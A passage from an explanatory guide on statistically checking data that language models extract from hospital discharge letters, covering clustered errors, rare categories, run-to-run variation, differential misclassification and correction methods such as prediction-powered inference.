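| Medications on admission | 1,659 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1.4 |

Part of the effect arises because two doctors reviewed 50 of the letters for each section, so some items count twice. For the physical examination, with about 22 items per letter, a design effect of 7.1 implies a ρ of about 0.3. Items within one section are probably more alike than the fields of a whole record, so 0.3 is probably too high for most tables, but it shows that 0.05 is not an extreme assumption.

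Checkers don't need to guess ρ if they have the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard error, which uses the sum of the deviations from the average score within each document:

SE = √(S₁² + S₂² + … + Sₖ²) / n

Here S₁ is the sum of the deviations in the first of k documents, and n is the number of values. Positive and negative deviations largely cancel out if the errors in a document are unrelated, but the sums are large if the errors tend to occur together. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, applied the method to reading tests with several questions per passage. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on one test, but only 1.10 times on another.

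The other common remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole documents. The checker draws 171 letters at random from the 171 in the sample, allowing repeats, keeps every value from each drawn letter, and calculates the accuracy. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Schwethelm and colleagues obtained their margins this way. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a comparison of language models on research ideas, resampling groups of six related pairs instead of single pairs widened the intervals by 11% to 27% but did not change the order of the models.

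Resampling cannot make up for a lack of documents. Five trial reports can be drawn with replacement in only 126 different combinations, and the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow. If the sample contains no errors, neither does any resample, and the interval is a single point at zero. The 3/n rule still applies in that case, but in the worst case n is the number of documents rather than the number of values.

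### Rare categories

A random sample may contain few or no cases of a rare category. If 1% of patients leave hospital against medical advice, a sample of 171 letters will contain fewer than two such cases on average and has an 18% chance of containing none. With none in the sample, the field could score 100% even if the model never identifies that category correctly.

Very small groups also produce misleading figures. Simmons and colleagues' reviewers found the type of model correct in all three modelling studies, a score of 100%, but a system that was right only 37% of the time would still get three out of three in one test out of 20. Yuan and Ramanathan's fixed sequence of steps handled twelve types of physical limit, and five of those types had at most five papers each. The typical error was a factor of ten million for one type, with two papers, and about 1.35 for another, with three.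 Neither figure is much help in predicting the error for the next paper of that type.

The hospital needs to plan the sample for rare categories separately. If it wants to estimate the share of unoperated patients that the model finds, expects about 90% and accepts a margin of 10 points, the formula gives 35 unoperated patients. When 5% of patients have no operation, a random sample would need about 700 letters to include that many. Drawing 35 names from the operating theatre's log of cancelled operations would be quicker, but it would miss patients for whom nobody planned surgery. Drawing at random from all patients whom the log does not list as operated on would avoid this problem.

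### Many fields at once

Suppose the hospital accepts a field only if the check shows, at the usual 5% significance level, that more than 95% of its values are right. Finding no errors in 59 independent values would be enough, because a field that is right exactly 95% of the time would pass with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, just under 5%. If ten fields are all at this borderline and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

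A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of fields. With ten fields, each needs 104 values without an error instead of 59, so the correction less than doubles the number of values to check. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by ten, the next with 5% divided by nine, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies this correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

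The hospital needs a correction if it will use each field that passes. It doesn't need one if it will use the table only when all ten fields pass, because a bad table would be accepted only if all its bad fields passed at the same time. However, requiring all fields to pass often leads to rejecting good tables.

### The same prompt, a different answer

A model may give a different value when the hospital runs the same letter again. Simmons and colleagues repeated each extraction ten times, and on average 7.1 of the ten answers were identical. The average was 9.4 for study design and 5.2 for the pandemic measures under study. Much of the variation was in wording, and the reviewers considered 69% of the differences acceptable.

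Many developers try to prevent this variation by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text. A setting of zero reduces the variation but does not remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), verdicts from GPT-4.1-mini still changed 7.9% of the time at temperature zero, compared with 13.9% at the normal setting. Some reasoning models ignore the setting without returning an error, as *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found with DeepSeek's R1.

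The overall score usually varies much less between runs than the individual values do. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), which tests the removal of personal details from medical notes, reports that the F1 score of one Claude-based method had a standard deviation of 0.005 over five runs. Individual values can still change when the score is steady. If a model gets 95% of haemoglobin values right in each of two runs, but its errors fall on mostly different letters, both runs score 95% although they differ on almost 10% of the letters.

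Yuan and Ramanathan ran their agent twice on the same 100 papers and could compare both results with the reference for 92 of them. The typical paper's error hardly changed between runs, but for seven papers it changed by at least a quarter. The two largest changes occurred because the agent chose a different physical scenario or rescaling. They note that their confidence intervals describe the variation between papers but not between runs.

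If the nurse checks a sample from the finished table that the hospital will use, the accuracy estimate applies to that table, even though another run would have produced different errors. If the hospital checks one run and then uses another, or keeps processing new letters, the variation between runs adds uncertainty to the estimate.

Running the model several times on the same letters reduces only part of that uncertainty. Miller splits the variance of the estimated accuracy into two parts:

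variance = (variance between items + average variance within an item / K) / n

K is the number of runs per item, and the variance between items arises because some are harder than others. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. The variance between items is then 1/12, and the average variance between runs on the same item is 1/6. Even an unlimited number of runs would therefore remove only two-thirds of the variance that remains with a single run. Checking more items reduces the contribution of both parts.

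Setting the temperature to zero in the same example makes each answer either always right or always wrong. The variance within items disappears, but the variance between items rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the original total for a single run. The accuracy estimate is therefore no more certain, even though the answers look more stable.

### No significant difference

A non-significant difference between the model's values and the reference values does not show that they agree, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. Suppose the model's haemoglobin values for 20 patients are 0.3 g/dL too high on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 g/dL. The p-value is about 0.4, but the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.4 to 1.0 g/dL. If the hospital can tolerate an average difference of at most 0.1 g/dL, the interval includes both tolerable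 and intolerable differences, so the test doesn't show whether the model is accurate enough on average. Checking fewer letters would have made a non-significant result, and therefore a mistaken conclusion of agreement, even more likely.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 letters, an average difference of 0.05 is highly statistically significant, even though its whole confidence interval, from 0.02 to 0.08, is within the tolerance. The hospital should therefore check whether the entire interval lies within limits it set beforehand, which is also the idea behind equivalence tests.

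Even a narrow interval around a zero average difference doesn't show that individual values agree. A haemoglobin column that has slipped by one row would pass a test of the average difference. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, has the same weakness because it compares only the number of disagreements in each direction. The hospital's operation field had five in each direction, so the p-value is 1, although the model had misclassified every unoperated patient.

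### When a check expires

The result of a check applies only to the model version, instructions and kind of document tested. Companies often update and withdraw models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight versions of open models identified the structure of a prompt. The provider withdrew four of the eight within ten weeks, so nobody can repeat the study as designed. Unannounced changes can also affect results. Yuan and Ramanathan added an automatic check of the model's identity after an unnoticed substitution affected one of their benchmarks.

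Switching to a new model can also change a conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared small judge models on the same chatbot answers. When patients had written with little detail, advice to seek medical care was significantly more common according to one model's judgments and significantly less common according to another's.

If the hospital has saved its old output and the nurse's verdicts, the nurse can check a new model version by rereading only the values that changed. Suppose 960 of 1,000 checked values were right, and the new version gives a different value in 40 cases. If 22 changes correct an error, 10 introduce one and 8 replace one wrong value with another, the new accuracy is 97.2%. The hospital should also run the same version twice if it can, to see how many values change even without a new version. It needs fresh letters if somebody has rewritten the instructions to fix errors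 in these letters, or if it wants to know how the model will handle a new letter template or letters from another hospital.

For a table that keeps growing, the hospital could check 20 random letters a month. Finding no errors in a given field across 20 letters rules out only error rates above about 14%. After six months without an error, that limit falls to 2.5%, provided that the model, instructions and letters have stayed the same.

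## Is data that passed the check safe to analyse?

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether patients become confused after surgery more often on its south ward than on its north ward. It has 5,000 letters from each ward, and the model fills in a yes-or-no field for confusion after surgery. The true rate is 10% on both wards.

The model's sensitivity is 0.90 on both wards. Its specificity is 0.98 on the north ward but 0.94 on the south ward. The south ward's letter template contains the sentence "Checked daily for confusion", which sometimes causes the model to wrongly record that the patient was confused.

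| | North ward | South ward |
|---|---|---|
| Confused patients marked "yes" | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.0% |
| Other patients marked "yes" | 0.90 × 0.02 = 1.8% | 0.90 × 0.06 = 5.4% |
| Rate in the model's column | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 93.6% |

Accuracy over both wards together is 95.4%, so the field could pass a check that required 95%. But in the model's column, confusion is 3.6 percentage points more common on the south ward, with a p-value below one in a million. This difference is false, and analysing more letters would make it more statistically significant.

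Checking each ward separately would help if the samples were large enough. A nurse who read 100 letters from each ward would find about 3 errors on the north ward and 6 on the south ward, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in specificity, the nurse would have to read about 410 letters from each ward. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models that label online conversations, found that whether labelling bias distorts a finding depends on where in the conversation the errors fall. It therefore recommends stratifying the checked sample by the structure of the planned analysis, which here means by ward.

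If the model had the same error rates on both wards, it would shrink real differences instead of creating false ones. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.94 on both, true rates of 10% and 20% would appear as 14.4% and 22.8%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 8.4 because the errors multiply it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, or 0.84.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in a simulation of 10,000 patients, half of whom received a new drug. Three simulated annotators recorded whether each patient had a side effect, and a regression estimated the drug's effect on the risk of having one.

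| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects among patients on the new drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects among the other patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the result closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more harmful.

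### How often do conclusions change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, compared conclusions drawn from model labels with conclusions drawn from human labels. They collected 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen models labelled texts that people had already labelled, using several versions of the instructions. Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, typically of the kind that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones, with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. They counted a model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one in statistical significance or direction.

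| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B (very small) | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found an effect where the human labels showed none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed an effect that the human labels showed | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found a significant effect in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Combined risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The combined risk weights hypotheses with and without an effect equally, so it is half the sum of the three rows above it. The top row is the most worrying because GPT-4o produced false effects three times as often as random labels, which seldom produce them. This suggests that the model's errors were related to the groups being compared.

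Accuracy was a poor guide to which conclusions would be wrong. Baumann and colleagues could explain only 15.4% of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and accuracy accounted for 7.7% of that, or about 1% of the total. In one task, a model with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The 1% somewhat understates the value of accuracy, because the calculation counted differences between tasks and between models separately. When F1 was below 0.5, the risk was usually above 40%. Agreement between the human annotators did not predict the risk either. Even models that passed the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a model can replace one person in a group, could give unreliable conclusions.

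The 31% needs some caution. A p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion, although the two results hardly differ. False effects were most common, at close to 70%, when the human result was near the 0.05 threshold, but error rates stayed high far from it too. Baumann and colleagues also removed texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct, and nobody knows how much this changed the result.

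A researcher could easily get a desired result on purpose. In the same data, at least one combination of model and instructions produced a significant effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. A hospital that tries several models should therefore choose one before it looks at the difference between wards, and report the results from all the models.

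GPT-4o was among the strongest models in this study but is now old. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran a smaller test with newer models, including GPT-5.5 from April 2026. For each of three datasets that people had already labelled in full, they repeated one regression with each model's labels.

On whether Republican legislators tweet more rudely than Democrats, the human labels gave a negative coefficient, but all ten combinations of model and instructions gave a positive one, and eight were statistically significant. The other two datasets were less alarming. The best version of GPT-5.5 nearly reproduced the human result on political threats in news articles. Every model labelled attack advertisements fairly accurately, but while the best models came close to the human result, others overstated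 the effect.

The reversal on rude tweets is weaker evidence against analysing checked data than it looks. Even the best of the ten combinations missed 47% of the rude tweets, so the field would probably have failed a check. The three datasets show that newer models do not remove the problem, but they are too few to show how far the 31% has fallen.

Yang and Wang found the same dependence on the choice of model in two published studies. In an experiment on a reading programme for 5,494 American schoolchildren, human graders' scores gave an effect of 0.44 on essay quality. Scores from eight models on the same essays gave lower estimates, from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the graders' (0.73) gave only a modest estimate, and the largest estimate came from a model with a correlation of 0.65. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that coverage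 linked officials with good economic news more than with bad, but labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite.

Models can err in opposite directions, so changing the model during a project is risky. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes a lenient model that makes an online forum look safer than it is, and another that makes public opinion look less polarised because it favours neutral answers.

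### Correcting an average

The hospital can use the nurse's sample to correct the result of the analysis, as well as to judge the model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method, whose simplest case is an average:

corrected average = model's average over the unread letters + average of (nurse's value − model's value) over the letters the nurse read

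Suppose the nurse reads 400 randomly chosen letters from the south ward. The model marks about 14.4% of the remaining 4,600 as "yes". In the 400, the nurse changes about 22 answers from "yes" to "no" and about 4 from "no" to "yes", so the nurse's "yes" rate is about 4.4 points lower than the model's. The corrected rate is 14.4% − 4.4%, or 10%.

The 95% confidence interval has to allow for chance in both averages. Its margin is

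1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's values / N)

where n is the number of letters the nurse read and N is the number the nurse didn't read. On the south ward the margin is 2.6 points. The nurse's 400 values alone would give 2.9 points, so the model's values add little. On the north ward, where the model makes fewer errors, the margin falls from 2.9 to 1.9 points, about what the nurse would achieve alone by reading 1,000 letters.

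For the difference between the wards, the three possible analyses compare as follows.

| Values used | Expected difference, south minus north | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model's only, 5,000 letters per ward | +3.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Nurse's only, 400 letters per ward | 0 | 4.2 points |
| Model's, corrected with the nurse's | 0 | 3.2 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the true answer, zero. The corrected interval is centred on zero, but if the south ward really had 3 points more confusion, the hospital would miss it more than half the time. The correction brings this loss of power, but the uncorrected analysis seemed to have more power only because its margin left out the model's errors.

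The method can even produce a wider interval than the nurse's values alone. For a field with a true rate of 10%, the nurse's values have a variance of 0.09, and the variance of the differences is roughly the share of letters the model gets wrong. The corrected interval is therefore wider once the model is wrong on more than about 9% of the letters. For a field that is "yes" for half the patients, the model could be wrong on almost 25% before this happens. *PPI++* (2023) gives the model's values less weight when they are less informative, which guards against this.

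Angelopoulos and colleagues make no assumption about how good the model is, but they need the letters the nurse read to be a random sample of the letters under study, and the model's instructions to be independent of that sample. They also treat the nurse's values as correct. If the template also misled the nurse into marking 4% of the south ward's unconfused patients as confused, the corrected rate would be 13.6%, and the false difference between the wards would reappear with a confidence interval that looked sound.

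### Correcting a regression

Most studies also need to adjust for other fields, such as the patient's age. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, builds a corrected value for each letter and then runs the ordinary regression on those values. For a letter the nurse didn't read, the corrected value is the prediction. For a letter the nurse read, it is

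prediction + (nurse's value − prediction) / probability that the nurse would read this letter

If the nurse reads 400 of 5,000 letters, each letter's probability of being read is 0.08. Where the prediction is "yes" (1) and the nurse says "no" (0), the corrected value is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.08, or −11.5. That value makes no sense for one patient, but the letter represents 12.5 letters, including 11.5 that the nurse did not read. The extreme values average out over the table, but they widen the confidence interval.

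The prediction can be the model's value itself, or a second, small statistical model can learn to predict the nurse's answer from the model's value and the other fields. The probability that the nurse reads a letter may differ between letters, as long as the hospital knows each probability and none is zero. For example, the hospital could have the nurse read a larger share of the letters from the south ward. But if the nurse picks letters that look interesting, nobody knows the probabilities, and the correction no longer works.

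*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* reports that, across 18 labelling tasks, the method had low bias and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It also warns that the method is sensitive to errors in the human labels. When Timoneda and Vallejo Vera applied the method to the rude tweets, it moved every estimate to within about 0.02 of the human result, even for a model that had mislabelled 48% of the tweets.

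The intervals were wide, however. With human labels for a random 10% of the tweets, the best model gave a corrected interval 0.30 wide and the worst gave one 0.46 wide. The human labels alone gave 0.25, so using the models made the estimate less precise. Combining three models, weighted by how well they predicted the human labels, narrowed the interval to about the width from the human labels alone. Human labels for every tweet gave an interval 0.08 wide.

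Wang and Li (2026) found larger gains with newer models in *Beyond Hard Labels*. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model Qwen3-32B label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and give a probability for each category. The typical error of the corrected coefficients was 8% to 21% lower than with the same number of human labels alone. Only a small part of this gain came from the probabilities, which lowered the error by at most 4% compared with keeping only each model's first choice.

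In one of their results, on the protest reports, every uncorrected set of model labels came closer to the full human result than any corrected one, because the models' bias was small and the correction, based on 450 human labels, added noise. On the news sentences, however, uncorrected probabilities from Qwen3-32B gave a larger error than 100 sentences labelled by people. A hospital with few human labels cannot tell whether its model's bias is small enough to skip the correction, and an interval computed from uncorrected labels will not account for that bias.

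Baumann and colleagues, who tested older models, concluded that human labels alone were usually the best choice. With 1,000 human labels, the combined risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower than for any method that used the models. The corrections reduced false effects, but they raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. With 100 human labels, the false-effect rate was around 10%. Random labels had an even lower rate, because a method that detects almost no effects also detects few false ones.

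### Letters with no right answer

Both corrections assume that every letter has one correct value. A doctor may write that a patient was "a little muddled on the first night", and careful nurses may disagree on whether that counts as confusion. Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice, once with every ambiguous text counted as "no" and once with every one counted as "yes". The true rate must lie between

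the share of clear "yes" letters, and the share of clear "yes" letters + the share of ambiguous letters

| | Clear "yes" | Ambiguous | Range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North ward | 9% | 2% | 9% to 11% |
| South ward | 8% | 5% | 8% to 13% |

With these invented figures, the south ward's confusion rate could be anywhere from 3 percentage points lower than the north ward's (8% against 11%) to 4 points higher (13% against 9%). Only a clearer rule, such as counting any mention of muddled thinking as confusion, would narrow this range, however many letters were read.

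The hospital can find the ambiguous letters without having someone read them all. Several models label every letter, and the letters they disagree on are a first guess at which ones are ambiguous. A person then judges which letters in a random sample are ambiguous, and the hospital uses those judgements to correct the guess, with the same arithmetic as in design-based supervised learning.

In a regression, labelling a text "yes" instead of "no" raises or lowers the coefficient by a known amount. The upper bound counts an ambiguous text as "yes" wherever that raises the coefficient and "no" wherever it lowers it, and the lower bound does the reverse. Nakamura and colleagues applied these bounds to 4,525 passages on climate change from United Nations speeches, to see which countries present it as a security threat. They reviewed 200 randomly chosen passages and judged 24 ambiguous. The bounds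 were much wider than the intervals from the uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning, and they showed that defensible readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the coefficient's sign.

The bounds are deliberately pessimistic. The difference between the wards reaches 4 points only if every ambiguous letter from the south ward means "yes" and every one from the north ward means "no". That is unlikely if doctors on both wards use "muddled" in the same way. But if they don't, an average over the possible readings would hide the resulting bias.

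| Method | What it assumes about people's labels | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-powered inference | They are correct and come from a random sample | A wider interval than the uncorrected one, and sometimes wider than with human labels alone |
| Design-based supervised learning | They are correct and the reading probabilities are known | The same, and more if the probabilities are very unequal |
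| Ambiguity-aware bounds | The reviewer recognises ambiguous texts and labels the clear ones correctly | A range that more data cannot narrow |

If the reviewer overlooks ambiguous texts, the bounds are too narrow. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever the reviewer can't rule out another reading.

### Fields that are right one at a time

A check that scores each field separately can miss false relations between fields. Suppose the hospital asks whether patients in severe pain are more likely to go to a nursing home. Of 1,000 patients, 300 went to one, and the model recorded every destination correctly. Its pain ratings were wrong for 100 patients. It wrongly rated 50 nursing home patients as in severe pain, perhaps because a nursing home suggested a bad recovery, and it missed the severe pain of 50 patients who went elsewhere.

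| | Went to a nursing home (300) | Went elsewhere (700) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe pain, nurse's values | 150 (50%) | 350 (50%) | 500 |
| Severe pain, model's values | 200 (67%) | 300 (43%) | 500 |

The pain field has 90% accuracy, a kappa of 0.80, and exactly the right share of patients in severe pain. The destination field has no errors. Yet the table shows a strong link between pain and nursing homes that is absent from the nurse's values.

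The errors would be easier to see if the checker ran the planned comparison on the checked letters twice, once with the model's values and once with the nurse's. In a random sample of 400 letters, the gap between the two groups of patients would be about 24 points using the model's values. It would be near zero using the nurse's values, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

Researchers who use models to simulate survey participants have faced the same problem. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. Each person saw one of 11 messages about climate change, or none, and then answered questions about their beliefs, support for policies and own actions. Three models received each participant's profile and predicted that person's answers.

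The language models' simulated answers were about as accurate as those of simple regressions fitted to the survey data. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average error on individual answers was 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of how much a message changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, twice the regressions' error. Across countries, the error in individual answers was only weakly correlated with the error in the messages' effects (0.10).

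Making the answers more realistic could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji tested instructions that included answers from similar real people. These instructions produced the most realistic answers for all three models but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine comparisons. The largest increase, from 8.4 to 44.2 points, was in Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of effects on people's actions.

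The simulated answers were also too consistent with each other. Among real people, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was 0.11. In the data from GPT-4o mini, it was 0.39 with ordinary instructions and 0.75 when the model was told to reason from a psychological theory. A researcher using those data to study whether beliefs lead to action would find a link several times too strong. Yet the theory-based instructions gave the most accurate treatment effects, so the exaggerated link cannot be the only source of error.

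Li and Ji tested models that are small by current standards, and all their experiments were about climate change. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) reports a related result from two even smaller models, which simulated answers to 42 questions from a survey of 30 European countries. When the instructions named the respondent's country, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was 0.52, but the models predicted hardly any of the differences between individuals within a country. Averaging the real answers from neighbouring countries gave a closer estimate of each country's average than the models did. A check of country averages would therefore have made the data look much more useful for studying individuals than they were.

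These results concern invented respondents, and a model that copies haemoglobin from a letter is far less likely to distort relations between variables. The risk rises when the model rates something or fills in a missing value, because its output can then depend on the rest of the record. If 200 letters omit the pain rating and the model infers one from the patient's age and discharge destination, any later analysis of pain will partly reflect the model's assumptions about old people and nursing homes.

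### Evidence beyond a reference

Researchers have other ways to check whether a field measures what it should, but they seldom use them. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers to find the 27 in their survey. Of the 50 measurement tasks in the survey, 8 had no validation, and 5 of those were used in the main analysis. Another 28 had only one kind of validation, usually a comparison with a reference.

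The comparisons varied in quality. One paper had reference values for 50 of its 68,000 posts. Several papers did not report how well their human annotators agreed. Another paper measured four concepts in news headlines and validated only the one most central to its research question.

For the confusion field, the hospital could look for several other kinds of evidence:

- *Expected relations.* Confused patients usually stay in hospital longer. If the column shows no such link, the model is probably recording something else.
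- *Unwanted relations.* The share of "yes" answers shouldn't rise with the length of the letter, unless confused patients really do have longer letters.
- *Cases with a known answer.* Patients who had no operation cannot have been confused after one, so every "yes" among them is an error. If these errors are more common on the south ward, the model's mistakes follow the comparison the hospital wants to make.

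The third check is especially useful here because the operating theatre's log identifies these patients without a nurse reading any letters. If each ward had 250 of them and the error rates were the same as for other patients, the model would mark about 5 as confused on the north ward and 15 on the south ward. *"You" Is Not Toxic* similarly recommends calculating statistics where there should be nothing to find.

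An expected relation is weaker evidence that a field works when the study is testing that same relation. If the hospital already suspects that the south ward has more confusion, the false difference of 3.6 points will look like proof that the field works. Validation should therefore use a well-established relation that the study is not testing.

The hospital also has to account for letters without a value. Desai and colleagues describe one paper whose researchers discarded texts that triggered a model's content filter, and another whose researchers repeated the request until the model returned a number. Either choice can bias an analysis if the affected texts differ from the rest. If the model more often refuses letters that describe violent or distressed behaviour, dropping the refused letters would remove some of the most severely confused patients, and a nurse who checks only the filled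 cells would never see their letters.
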